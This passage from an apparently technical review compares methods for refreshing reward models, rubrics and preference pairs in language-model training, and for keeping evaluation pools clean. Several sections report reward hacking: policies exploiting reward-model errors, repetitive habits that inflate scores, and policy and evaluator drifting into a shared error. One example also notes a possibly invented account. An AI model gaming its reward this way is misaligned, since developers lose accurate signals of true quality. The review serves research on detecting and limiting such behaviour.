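This loop adds no new judgements of quality, because the policy supplies only new text and the labels come from the reward model's existing scores. The update may widen score differences that had become too small to guide the policy, but it cannot directly correct a wrong ranking. This problem is more serious under the paper's assumption that policy training moves towards responses the reward model misjudges. The paper concludes that the policy therefore supplies useful hard examples, but a response with an inflated score will tend to be above the average, and the update will then raise its score further.

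SAVE raised the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks slightly, from 76.0% to 76.7% or 77.3%, depending on the policy. Further training on a fixed preference dataset raised it to 76.4%. With the policy frozen, SAVE reached 76.4% and 76.5%, so the policy's changes contributed 0.3 and 0.8 points. Accuracy dropped to about 69% when the researchers replaced the learned estimate with each group's plain average.

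They then compared policies trained from Qwen3-4B. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on a newer version of Arena-Hard, both judged by GPT-4.1-mini.

| Reward model used in training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.0% | 31.9% |
| Original, fixed | 51.7% | 30.2% |
| Updated along with the policy | 53.3% | 33.5% |
| Finished SAVE model, fixed, with a fresh policy | 54.2% | 33.9% |

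Both uses of SAVE beat the original reward model, but the best results came from a reward model that stayed fixed while a new policy trained on it. The gain may therefore come more from having a better reward model than from updating it at every step to match the policy.

### Why a fixed rubric saturates

Several newer methods replace the reward model with a list of criteria, or rubric, as in *Chasing the Tail*. Developers can read and change the criteria, which they can't do with a reward model's parameters. But once a response meets every criterion in a fixed rubric, further improvements can't raise its score.

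A modest improvement in the policy can leave many prompts with no variance in reward. Suppose a rubric has four criteria, the policy writes eight responses, and each response meets each criterion independently 95% of the time. All eight responses then receive full marks in 19% of cases. If the rate rises to 99%, this happens in 72% of cases. Those prompts no longer improve the policy, even if some of the responses are much better than others.

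Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, say that strict criteria can give responses uniformly low scores early in training, the opposite of saturation. They also warn that saturation encourages shortcuts that satisfy the criteria without improving the answer.

### Rubrics trained on earlier and later responses

*EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a single Qwen3-8B model as both the policy and the rubric generator. As the rubric generator, the model writes criteria for a prompt without seeing any response. A frozen judge with 1.7 billion parameters then scores each response against those criteria, from 0 to 1. Training alternates between the two roles every 50 steps.

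To train the rubric generator, the researchers need pairs with a known winner. EvoLM gets them mainly by temporal contrast, in which a response from the current policy counts as better than one the policy wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier. The generator writes several rubrics for the prompt, and each one earns

0.7 · (J(later) − J(earlier)) + 0.3 · F,

where J is the judge's score under that rubric, and F is 1 if the rubric has a valid format and 0 otherwise. A valid rubric that gives the two responses 0.8 and 0.5 earns 0.51, whereas one that gives both full marks earns 0.30. Training therefore favours rubrics that still separate the policy's recent responses from its older ones.

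The researchers also tried two other ways to create preference pairs. In one, the policy guesses which question a response was answering and then answers that question. The new response counts as worse than the original because it may miss the point of the original question. In the other, the policy answers the same question with and without seeing the rubric, and the answer written with the rubric counts as better.

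The criteria became more concrete during training. The share that were only short labels fell from 21.9% to 0.3%, and the share that included a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. For one mathematics problem, a single criterion with 80% of the weight required a maximum area of 144. The rubric generator had worked out the answer, so the small judge only had to check for it. The new information comes from the larger model's knowledge. If that model gets the answer wrong, the judge will penalise correct responses.

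The next table compares policies trained for 500 steps with different rewards. The 12 benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, and they include AlpacaEval, the only open-ended one. RewardBench 2 tests how well a reward model or rubric picks the better response.

| Source of reward | Average of 12 benchmarks | AlpacaEval | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
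| Skywork, a fixed reward model | 59.7% | 28.3% | 86.4% |
| Rubrics by GPT-4.1 | 66.7% | 45.5% | 36.6% |
| Rubrics by untrained Qwen3-8B | 67.5% | 45.9% | 26.2% |
| Best generator trained first, then frozen | 68.3% | 35.1% | 46.0% |
| EvoLM | 69.3% | 42.2% | 46.0% |

Li and colleagues attribute the poor result with Skywork to overoptimisation. They may be right, but Skywork also differs from the rubrics in form and training data, so the 9.6-point gap doesn't measure staleness alone. The fairer comparisons show smaller gains. EvoLM's 1.8-point lead over untrained rubrics comes entirely from the two coding benchmarks, and on the other ten, its average is slightly lower than theirs. On AlpacaEval, it did worse than both sets of untrained rubrics. The experiment therefore gives little support for co-training on open-ended tasks, where developers most need a learned reward.

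In the ablations, the reward for a valid format was essential, because without it the share of valid rubrics fell from over 85% to 23%. Most other choices changed the policy's results only slightly. Training on temporal contrast alone gave an average of 69.3%, and each of the other two sources gave 68.6%. Combining all three gave 67.8%, although this is the default in the paper's description of the method. Comparing responses 5–20 steps apart gave 68.6%, and 100–300 steps apart gave 68.9%. Alternating every 2 steps gave 67.9%, and every 100 steps 68.7%. Judges with 0.6, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters gave 67.9%, 66.5%, 67.1% and 69.0%, with no clear trend. A simpler reward for the rubric generator gave 69.5%. Given this much variation, EvoLM's 1.0-point lead over a generator trained in advance isn't strong evidence that the rubrics must keep changing.

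Other tests suggest that the rubrics did improve, though they remained far from reliable. On health questions, their ranking of two responses matched the ranking from expert-written rubrics 58.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% for untrained Qwen3-8B. On research questions, the figures were 59.3% and 57.2%.

### When to change the rubric

Regular updates don't necessarily prevent saturation. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, followed EvoLM's fixed schedule for 1,000 steps and tested it on 100 prompts at intervals. At step 200, 32% of the prompts had responses that all received the same reward. This share was 27–29% between steps 400 and 800, then rose to 44% at step 1,000.

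RACE, a method from Chen and colleagues, updates the rubric generator when the rewards stop separating responses. For each prompt with nearly equal rewards, it measures how much the responses differ in wording and meaning. If they are alike, it leaves the prompt out of the policy update. If they differ, it treats the rubric as the problem and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as a training pair. Rubric training begins when the rewards persistently fail to separate responses and ends when progress levels off. Chen and colleagues report better results than the strongest fixed schedule on all eight tasks.

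The label on each saved pair is the weak point because it comes from the rubric that just failed to separate the responses. If the scores tie exactly, a fixed rule decides which response counts as better. The new rubric is then rewarded for widening a difference that may be arbitrary.

EvoRubrics updates the policy and rubric generator at every step, using the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge. It also compares its rubrics with those supplied with the medical dataset HealthBench. A new rubric gets a higher reward if it separates the policy's responses, covers varied criteria and resembles the supplied rubric. Its reward also increases if using it to revise a response raises that response's score on the supplied rubric.

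### Penalties for new habits

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, keep a reward model trained on human preferences and correct it during training. Their method, Dynalize, sets the reward for a response y to

r(y) − 0.5 · (number of active penalties that y triggers).

Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses with their scores. It looks for undesirable habits in the responses that the reward model favours, and can propose one new penalty for a habit that appears in answers to at least two prompts. A smaller judge then checks every new response against all active penalties. Dynalize drops a penalty once none of the sampled responses triggers it.

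A harmless phrase can become a problem when a model uses it in too many replies. In the clinical counselling experiment, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60% when the researchers used the reward model alone. In creative writing, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic".

The penalty works only while some responses still avoid the habit, because training compares each response with the average for its prompt. If 60% of the responses begin with "Okay", the penalty lowers their reward by 0.2 relative to the average and raises the others' by 0.3. If all of them do, the penalty cancels out. Dynalize therefore has to find habits early. With 16 responses per prompt, as in this experiment, if 99% of responses have a habit, only 15% of prompts will have at least one response without it.

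The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps and used outside benchmarks to estimate true quality.

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Average over steps 150–200 | Reward-model score over the same steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
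| Creative writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward model's scores rose while benchmark results declined. Stopping training when benchmark results peaked would have closed about two thirds of the late-training gap with Dynalize in counselling and 60% in creative writing, but a developer would need an outside benchmark to find that peak. Dynalize also reached a higher peak.

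Baldo and colleagues then retrained the reward model on the behaviours that Dynalize had identified. The policy still found ways to exploit it, and training with penalties still gave better results than using the reward model alone. Correcting known faults therefore doesn't stop a policy from finding others. The new data targeted known behaviours instead of recording people's choices between current responses, so this was not a full refresh round.

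### When the policy and the evaluator drift together

The main objection to these methods is that the policy and its evaluator can come to share an error. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this is a particular risk when both are built on the same model. Their agreement would then look like confirmation, and scores inside the training loop would keep rising despite the error.

Temporal contrast shows how this could happen. Suppose training raises the share of the policy's responses that contain exact figures from 30% to 60% but lowers the share that are accurate from 80% to 70%. A rubric that checks only for exact figures scores the later responses 0.3 higher on average, while one that checks only for accuracy scores them 0.1 lower. The rubric generator therefore learns to reward exact figures and drop accuracy, the criterion that would have revealed the decline. The policy then learns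 to include even more figures. Mutual-Taught has the same weakness, because it also assumes that later responses are better.

To test training without an outside standard, Ding and colleagues made a version of EvoRubrics that removed the supplied HealthBench rubrics from training and used the policy's own responses to judge each new rubric. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on HealthBench's hard questions, another medical test (RaR-Medicine) and a general instruction-following test (FollowBench).

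| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.5% | 56.0% | 47.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 23.8% | 45.7% | 38.8% |
| Fixed HealthBench rubrics | 27.8% | 42.2% | 32.5% |
| EvoRubrics with supplied rubrics | 36.6% | 60.5% | 53.9% |
| EvoRubrics without supplied rubrics | 34.0% | 41.7% | 34.5% |

Without the supplied rubrics, the policy kept most of its gain on HealthBench but fell well below the original model on the other two tests. A developer who measured only HealthBench would have missed these losses. Joint drift may not be the cause, because fixed rubrics led to similar losses and much of the decline had already occurred during supervised fine-tuning, which came before reinforcement learning in every trained version. Each result also comes from a single run.

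Most of the methods keep something fixed that could limit drift, but each such anchor misses certain errors.

| Method | What stays fixed | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Direct RLAIF | The judge | Faults that the judge overlooks or rewards |
| Reward Learning on Policy | Human labels on old pairs | Mistakes that most new responses share |
| Mutual-Taught | The original reward model, as the starting point for each update | Faults that this reward model already favours |
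| SAVE | Nothing in the reward model after training begins | Any error that its own scores reinforce |
| EvoLM and RACE | The judge | Missing criteria and wrong expected answers |
| EvoRubrics | The judge and the supplied rubrics | Qualities that the supplied rubrics leave out |
| Dynalize | The human-trained reward model, the judge and the model that proposes penalties | Faults that the proposing model doesn't recognise |

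In EvoLM, freezing the judge keeps its standards from changing, but this offers limited protection because the criteria are supplied to it. If a rubric lists the answer as 144 when it is 169, a perfectly consistent judge will reward the wrong answer every time. Old human labels constrain the reward model only where new responses resemble old ones, and a supplied rubric can become saturated like any other.

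The anchors therefore need checking as the policy improves. People outside the training loop can compare a small sample of current responses and see whether their choices still match the evaluator's. None of these methods removes the need for this check, but it takes far fewer human labels than a full refresh round.

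## When old or borrowed pairs do as well as fresh ones

A refresh round is worth its cost only if it beats training again on existing pairs and borrowing responses from another model, both of which are cheaper. Most direct comparisons of these sources use DPO, which trains directly on the pairs, so researchers can change where the responses come from without changing the rest of the training.

### The early case for fresh pairs

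In 2024, Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared online training, in which the policy keeps writing new responses, with offline training on a fixed dataset. Online training did better at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. Neither the coverage of the fixed dataset nor the quality of its responses explained the gap, which remained when the researchers changed the loss function or used larger policies. The offline policies were better than the online ones at telling which of two responses people would prefer, but worse at writing good responses.

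Song and colleagues offered a theoretical explanation in the same year, based on whether the old data include the responses that a better policy would give. Let μ(y) be the probability that the source of the old data writes response y to a prompt, and π(y) the probability under a policy that training might reach. The data cover that policy if there is a constant C such that

π(y) ≤ C · μ(y) for every response y.

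In words, the policy may write any response at most C times as often as the old source did. If the old source gives an excellent answer once in 10,000 attempts and a better policy would give it half the time, C must be at least 5,000. Examples of what the better policy does are then very rare in the old data.

Song and colleagues proved that offline methods such as DPO need a single bound, C, on the ratio between a response's probability under any possible policy and its probability in the data. Online reinforcement learning needs this bound only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the starting model. The offline requirement is extreme because one possible policy always writes the response that is rarest in the data.

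Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, state a simpler result for a good response y that could never have appeared in the pairs. A step of DPO leaves its probability unchanged:

πₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y) if μ(y) = 0.

This can be exactly true only if training adjusts each response separately. A language model uses the same parameters for all its responses, so training on some changes the probability of others, but the data do not ensure that good ones become more likely.

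Coverage depends on which responses a dataset contains, not on how old they are. Responses from several strong models may cover a better policy's answers more fully than a weak policy's own samples do.

### Old and fresh pairs in four orders

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained three models for two rounds each. In each round, the pairs came either from the model being trained or from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses by many different models. The same automatic judge, PairRM, labelled both kinds of pairs. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

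| Pairs used | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Old | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Fresh | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Old, then old | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Old, then fresh | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Fresh, then old | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Fresh, then fresh | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama-3, which its developers had already tuned for chat, gained more from fresh pairs every time. Zephyr, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning, gained more from old pairs at first, but then gained four times as much from fresh pairs as from another round of old ones. Starting with fresh pairs left it 11 to 14 points behind the best order. Phi-2 did better with old pairs, but only by 0.2 to 1.8 points. With 805 instructions, a win rate near 5% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so neither source clearly helped.

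To find out which property of the old pairs mattered, the researchers also trained Zephyr on pairs of responses written by Llama-3, which they rated as better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, the Llama-3 pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by only 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own pairs did (5.6) and far less than UltraFeedback's (12.7). After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round added 8.6 points with the Llama-3 pairs, 12.5 with Zephyr's own pairs and 3.0 with more UltraFeedback pairs.

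Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs variety early in training and quality later. The claim about variety is plausible but not certain, since a varied dataset can have lower average quality and still contain better preferred responses. In the second round, Zephyr's own pairs led Llama-3's only after the win rates were adjusted for length. Before the adjustment, the rates were 36.9% for Zephyr's pairs and 37.0% for Llama-3's.

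The paper also proposes a test that a developer can run before training. For each prompt, the developer takes two responses from the current policy and two from the old dataset, and a judge compares each new response with each old one. If the policy's responses win more than half the time, the developer trains on fresh pairs, and otherwise on old ones. Llama-3's responses won 62% of comparisons at the start, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. After a round of training on old pairs, Zephyr's won 66%.

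Across five models with three starting points each, the test picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses, when it won 58% of the comparisons but still gained more from old pairs. This result is less impressive than it looks, because nine of the 15 cases involve Phi-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, whose win rates never reached 10%.

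Fresh pairs can also do harm. When the researchers replaced DPO with SLiC-HF, another method that trains directly on pairs, a round of training on old pairs brought Llama-3's win rate to 28.9%, and a further round on fresh pairs cut it to 12.7%. They suspect the training method, because the win rate didn't collapse with DPO.

### Checkable answers and open-ended tasks

Tang and colleagues found that the gap between online and offline training was smallest on general chat. This led Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, to suspect that the value of fresh responses depends on the task. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback's prompts, using either the dataset's two responses or the best and worst of several responses from the model. A 27-billion-parameter reward model labelled both sets.

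Win rates with fresh pairs were 5.7 points higher than with old pairs on mathematics and 7.0 higher on coding, but 2.9 lower on creative writing and 3.3 lower on personal recommendations. Longer answers did not explain the difference. Each category is only part of AlpacaEval 2, and even with 100 prompts, its win rate would have a standard error of more than 4 points, so the advantage of old pairs on open-ended tasks could be due to chance.

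Over all tasks, the two sources did nearly equally well. An equal mix of the two did better than either alone, although every method trained on the same number of pairs. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model and prompts | Old pairs | Fresh pairs | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B, HelpSteer2 | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |
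| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |

The Tülu model here had been through supervised fine-tuning only. Making the policy's own responses more varied did not help, so variety alone does not explain the gain from mixing. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, lowered the win rate slightly, and asking the model for different answers cut it to 21.4%. Both methods made the responses more varied but also worse. The old responses added variety without that loss of quality, and keeping only the best 40% of the old pairs improved the mixture further.

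Li and Khashabi also tested HyPO, a method by Song and colleagues that trains on old pairs but uses fresh, unlabelled responses to estimate the KL penalty. On UltraFeedback, it raised Tülu's win rate from 14.2% to 18.1%, while Llama's stayed at 27.9%. Without any new labels, Tülu therefore got more than half the gain that mixing gave it.

### Borrowing from a stronger model

UltraFeedback's responses come from models ranging from GPT-4 to much smaller ones. A developer can instead have one strong model write every response. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared pairs written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with pairs from the policy itself, using the best and worst of five responses for each pair. Qwen's pairs were clearly better for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

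The advantage of a model's own pairs largely disappeared for models that had already been tuned for chat. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 46.9% on AlpacaEval 2 with Qwen's pairs and 48.1% with its own. Gemma-2-9B-it scored 65.8% with Qwen's pairs and 68.4% with its own, and the smaller Gemma-2-2B-it scored 50.7% and 50.4%. The source of the borrowed pairs also mattered. With Athene-70B's responses, Gemma-2-9B-it scored only 57.2%, more than 11 points lower than with its own.

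Borrowing also requires a stronger model to borrow from. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters improved open models from the Qwen family for legal and tax work. The company avoided large-scale distillation, which means training on a stronger model's output, because it needs a stronger model to learn from and the trained model usually can't surpass that one. The developer of a leading model has the same problem with borrowed pairs.

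### Pairs of mixed origin

A common compromise is to use the stronger model's response as the preferred one and the policy's own response as the rejected one. The pair then shows both what to imitate and what the policy currently does instead. Pan and colleagues show that when the policy keeps generating the rejected responses during training, DPO comes close to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred ones.

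The reason is a short calculation. While margins are near zero, the gradient of the DPO loss is approximately

−(β/2) · (average of ∇log π(winner) − average of ∇log π(loser)).

The losers are samples from the policy, so the second average is the sum of π(y) · ∇log π(y) over all responses. This equals the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always one. This leaves the gradient for imitating the winners, and the next term in the approximation adds a small KL penalty.

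In an experiment with Tülu 3 8B, regenerating the losing responses throughout training also brought little or no benefit. With UltraFeedback's prompts and the best available response as the winner, supervised fine-tuning scored 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2, DPO with fresh losers 37.6%, and ordinary DPO with the worst old responses as losers 36.5%. On the Open Assistant 2 dataset, the scores were 18.7%, 19.0% and 20.9%, respectively.

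The theoretical result is different if the policy's responses stay fixed while it trains. Suppose the stronger model, which supplies the winners, uses headings in 60% of its answers, the policy, which supplies the losers, uses them in 20%, and headings make no difference to quality. The odds of a heading are then six times as high among winners as among losers. Another of Pan and colleagues' theorems implies that the policy that minimises the DPO loss has 6^(1/β) times the original odds of using a heading, or about 60 million times when β is 0.1. Real training stops far short of that, but it still moves the policy towards using headings in every answer. If the losers are regenerated as the policy trains, this effect fades once the policy uses headings about as often as the stronger model.

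Evidence from fixed mixed pairs is less favourable. DPO tends to make texts outside the pair more likely, and the 2024 paper *3D-Properties* found that this does less damage when the policy wrote both responses. Wang and colleagues added one response from Qwen to four from the policy and trained with the weighted variant of DPO. Gemma-2-9B-it reached 72.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 68.4% for ordinary DPO on its own pairs, but Llama-3 fell from 48.1% to 36.1%. The weighted loss may explain much of Llama's drop, since Llama scored almost as low with it on other data.

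### Separating the author from the quality

These results look contradictory partly because changing the source of responses usually changes three things at once: who wrote them, how good they are, and how well they suit the policy at its current stage of training. *InCo-DPO* comes closest to separating who wrote the responses from how good they are. In the InCo-DPO method, the stronger model writes the first two to eight tokens of a response and the policy writes the rest. The researchers also had the policy rewrite Qwen's complete responses in its own words.

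The table compares four sources for Gemma-2-9B-it. "Fit" measures how probable a response's tokens are under the policy, on a scale where the policy's own samples score near 1.

| Author of the responses | Average reward | Fit | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8% | 54.6% |
| Qwen, rewritten by the policy | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4% | 56.9% |
| The policy | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4% | 56.8% |
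| Qwen for a few tokens, then the policy | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9% | 60.8% |

In the three rows with almost equal reward, results improve as fit improves. In the two rows with almost equal fit, the one with the higher reward has the better result. Quality and authorship both seem to matter, and Qwen's better answers roughly made up for their poorer fit once the policy had rewritten them. The last row has an advantage because the researchers searched for the best settings for their own method but used recommended settings for training on the policy's responses. A higher reward also doesn't always mean a better answer. In one example, the policy declined to describe a specific event, but given the opening "A few years ago", it recounted one in detail that may have been invented.

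Pan and colleagues varied quality more directly by sorting five existing responses to each UltraFeedback prompt by reward. With the worst response as the loser, improving the winner from the fourth-best to the best raised Tülu's win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. With the best response as the winner, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% whichever response was the loser. Li and Khashabi started from the same Tülu model and reached 14.2% with old pairs and 20.6% with their mixture. These scores aren't directly comparable with Pan and colleagues' because the set-ups differ, and even the starting model scored 12.7% in one paper and 8.5% in the other. Still, a developer could gain a good deal by choosing better winners from old data before generating new responses.

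A small share of fresh data added to this gain. When 10% of the data came from the policy, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with good preferred responses, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% with poor ones. Doubling the share to 20% brought no further improvement. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics also rose slightly, while a truthfulness score fell by about two points with good preferred responses.

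The third variable, the stage of training, matters largely because it affects the other two. A round on old pairs made Zephyr's own responses better than most of those in UltraFeedback, so Zephyr could then learn less from that dataset. But knowing that a model has had only supervised fine-tuning isn't enough to predict whether fresh pairs will work better than old ones, because the two were about equally good for Tülu.

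### Old pairs from the policy itself

In all the DPO experiments so far, the "old" responses came from other models, some of them much better than the policy. After several refresh rounds, a developer's old pairs come from weaker versions of the same policy, so they lack the quality of a stronger model's responses and the variety that comes from using many models. Good results with UltraFeedback therefore support borrowing pairs, but they are much weaker evidence for reusing stale ones.

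*MORPH* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison closer to this situation, though not with a language model. Its system takes examples of one kind of content, such as a particular style of click-seeking video, and generates a vector for a search engine. The search should return items that match the examples and have a target attribute. Running the search labels each candidate vector automatically, so one machine can label 400,000 in under an hour.

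One version generated its candidates once, from the model before preference training. The full version regenerated them in each round, kept some constructed candidates throughout, and discarded pairs whose loser matched the examples better than the winner. The full version was significantly better on both tests for three of four collections of content. On the fourth, the version that generated candidates once was better.

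The filter may account for some of the difference. Training of the full version also stopped at a point chosen on validation data, while the other version always stopped after 100 steps. On the fourth collection, the full version hardly improved on the model before preference training, gaining 0.5 points on one test and losing about 0.4 on the other. As a sensible safeguard, the method accepts a new round only if the search results improve on validation cases, and otherwise keeps the earlier model.

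### When a refresh is likely to repay its cost

The case for a refresh is strongest when the policy already writes better responses than those in the old pairs, no much stronger model is available, and the task has answers that someone can check. Sun and colleagues' test can establish the first condition with 400 judgements on 100 prompts, under 2% of the 22,000 comparisons that Anthropic's crowdworkers made in about five weeks. The test can err when the result is close to half, so a short trial run with each source is worthwhile in that case.

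If the old responses still win most of the comparisons, it makes sense to train on them first, using the best response to each prompt as the preferred one. A borrowed dataset can serve the same purpose for a model that has only been through supervised fine-tuning. For a model already tuned for chat, borrowed pairs will probably work no better than pairs of its own responses, and a few opening words from the stronger model may be more useful than its complete answers.

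In cases between these, a developer can reasonably start with a partial refresh, replacing a tenth of the pairs and paying for more only if the policy improves. Keeping good pairs from the old data in the mixture costs nothing and helped in every comparison by Li and Khashabi.

The balance between old and fresh pairs could change with the source of the labels and the use of a separate reward model. Automatic judges labelled all the pairs in the main DPO comparisons, so old responses came with new and consistent labels. A developer who reuses old human labels may get less from them, and one who pays people for new labels would pay much more for fresh pairs. Training with a separate reward model strengthens the case for refreshing, since new rounds reduced overoptimisation in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues.

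## Keeping an evaluation pool out of training

A developer who tries a partial refresh and pays for more only if the policy improves must be able to tell whether it has improved. According to premise 4, only data kept out of training can show this. Developers therefore set aside an evaluation pool of prompts, pairs and labels that they never use to train the policy or the reward model, or to select training data. Information from the pool can still reach training indirectly, in several ways.

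### What to hold back

Developers should hold back whole prompts or conversations, with all their responses and labels, rather than split a dataset at random pair by pair. At Anthropic, a conversation typically produced about four comparisons, so a random split would put some turns of a conversation in the training data and others in the pool. Rankings cause the same problem because the pairs from one ranking share responses.

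Developers also have to keep paraphrases of the pool's prompts out of training. For reinforcement learning, Bai and colleagues combined 137,000 prompts from their comparisons with 369,000 written by a language model that was shown about ten human queries as examples. If such examples include prompts from the pool, some of the new prompts may be close copies that a search for identical text won't find. It is safer to take the examples only from training prompts.

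Prompts can also leak from one test to another. Most early benchmarks for reward models reused prompts from the benchmarks that developers use to test policies. A developer who picks a reward model on those prompts and then reports the policy's score on the same benchmark has used that benchmark for both selection and evaluation. The newer *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) took about 70% of its prompts from unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, and checked all its prompts for overlap with 20 common evaluations.

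Where possible, the judge that scores the pool should also be separate from the one that picks winners for the training pairs. If the same judge does both and overrates confident answers, the policy learns to sound confident and scores well on the pool, even on new prompts. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, is partly protected. It chooses among checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) using a separate set of questions, none of which appear in the final benchmarks. But the judge that scores this set also provides the training reward, so the set can show whether the policy earns that reward on new questions, but not whether the reward is right. The same risk arises when a policy and its evaluator drift together.

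### Choosing on the same pool again and again

Developers can overfit to a pool without training on it, by using it to make decisions. Suppose 20 checkpoints each have a true win rate of 50% against the same reference. On 1,000 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points. If the errors were independent, the top checkpoint would score about 3 points above its true win rate. Checkpoints from one run tend to succeed on the same prompts, so the real effect is smaller. But if the developers then adjust the training settings to suit that checkpoint and choose again on the same pool, the errors can build up.

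Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how large the effect can be. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. The analyst then built a classifier that predicted the label by a vote of the 500 most strongly correlated attributes. Its accuracy was over 63% on the held-out set and about 50% on fresh data.

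A short calculation gives the same figure. On the held-out set, the correlation of a random attribute with the label has a standard deviation of 0.01. The attributes that pass the analyst's test have correlations above 0.01, averaging about 0.015, so the analyst's look at the held-out set gives each one a tiny advantage. Across 500 attributes, these advantages shift the vote towards the correct label by about 7.6, while the vote's standard deviation is √500, or 22.4. A normal variable with that mean and standard deviation is positive, and the vote therefore correct, 63% of the time.

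Dwork and colleagues proposed Thresholdout, an algorithm that gives the analyst only indirect access to the held-out set. For each quantity the analyst asks about, it compares the training average with the held-out average. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, and the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. Otherwise it returns the held-out figure with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the experiment with random labels. The guarantee doesn't require the estimate being checked to come from training data, so a developer could use a separate validation set for everyday decisions and consult the pool only to check them.

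Short answers help because they limit how far later models can depend on the pool. After 20 yes-or-no answers, there are 2²⁰ possible histories, or about a million. For one model fixed in advance, the chance that its accuracy on 4,000 independent pairs differs from its true accuracy by more than 5 percentage points is at most 4 in a billion. Multiplying by a million histories bounds that chance at 0.4% for whichever model the developer has by then. With only 1,000 pairs, the same calculation gives no guarantee.

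A recent experiment suggests that reusing evaluation examples often does little practical harm. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose changes to a program that classifies types of forest cover. Each of 30 runs lasted 200 rounds and used the same 2,000 evaluation examples throughout. Under the simplest rule, which adopted whichever proposal scored best, 75 of the adopted changes (about 19%) brought no real improvement. The researchers' method, REUSE, reveals only which change it has adopted, if any, and accounts for every possible sequence of earlier decisions. It adopted no false improvements. The final programs were about equally good, at 7.04 and 7.02 points above the starting accuracy, and the reused examples overstated the simple rule's gain by only 0.43 points.

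*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites similar evidence, including a review of many machine learning competitions that found little substantial overfitting. One explanation is that tests with many possible answers are harder to overfit. Preference labels have only two values, so they lack this protection. Reporting detailed results also increases the risk of overfitting. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that the test set needed for valid reuse can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. Reporting separate scores for accuracy, tone and safety after every run therefore makes a pool unreliable sooner than reporting one overall score.

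Keeping an evaluation pool out of training isn't enough if every decision depends on results from that pool. A workable arrangement is to choose checkpoints using a separate set and look at the evaluation pool once per round.

### Two reward models from one dataset

Bai and colleagues also held data back from the reward model that trained the policy. They split the comparisons collected before their weekly rounds in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against one and used the other only for testing. The two gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the test model, because the policy had begun to exploit errors that came from the training model's half of the data. The researchers repeated the experiment with models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters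 and found that larger reward models were harder to exploit.

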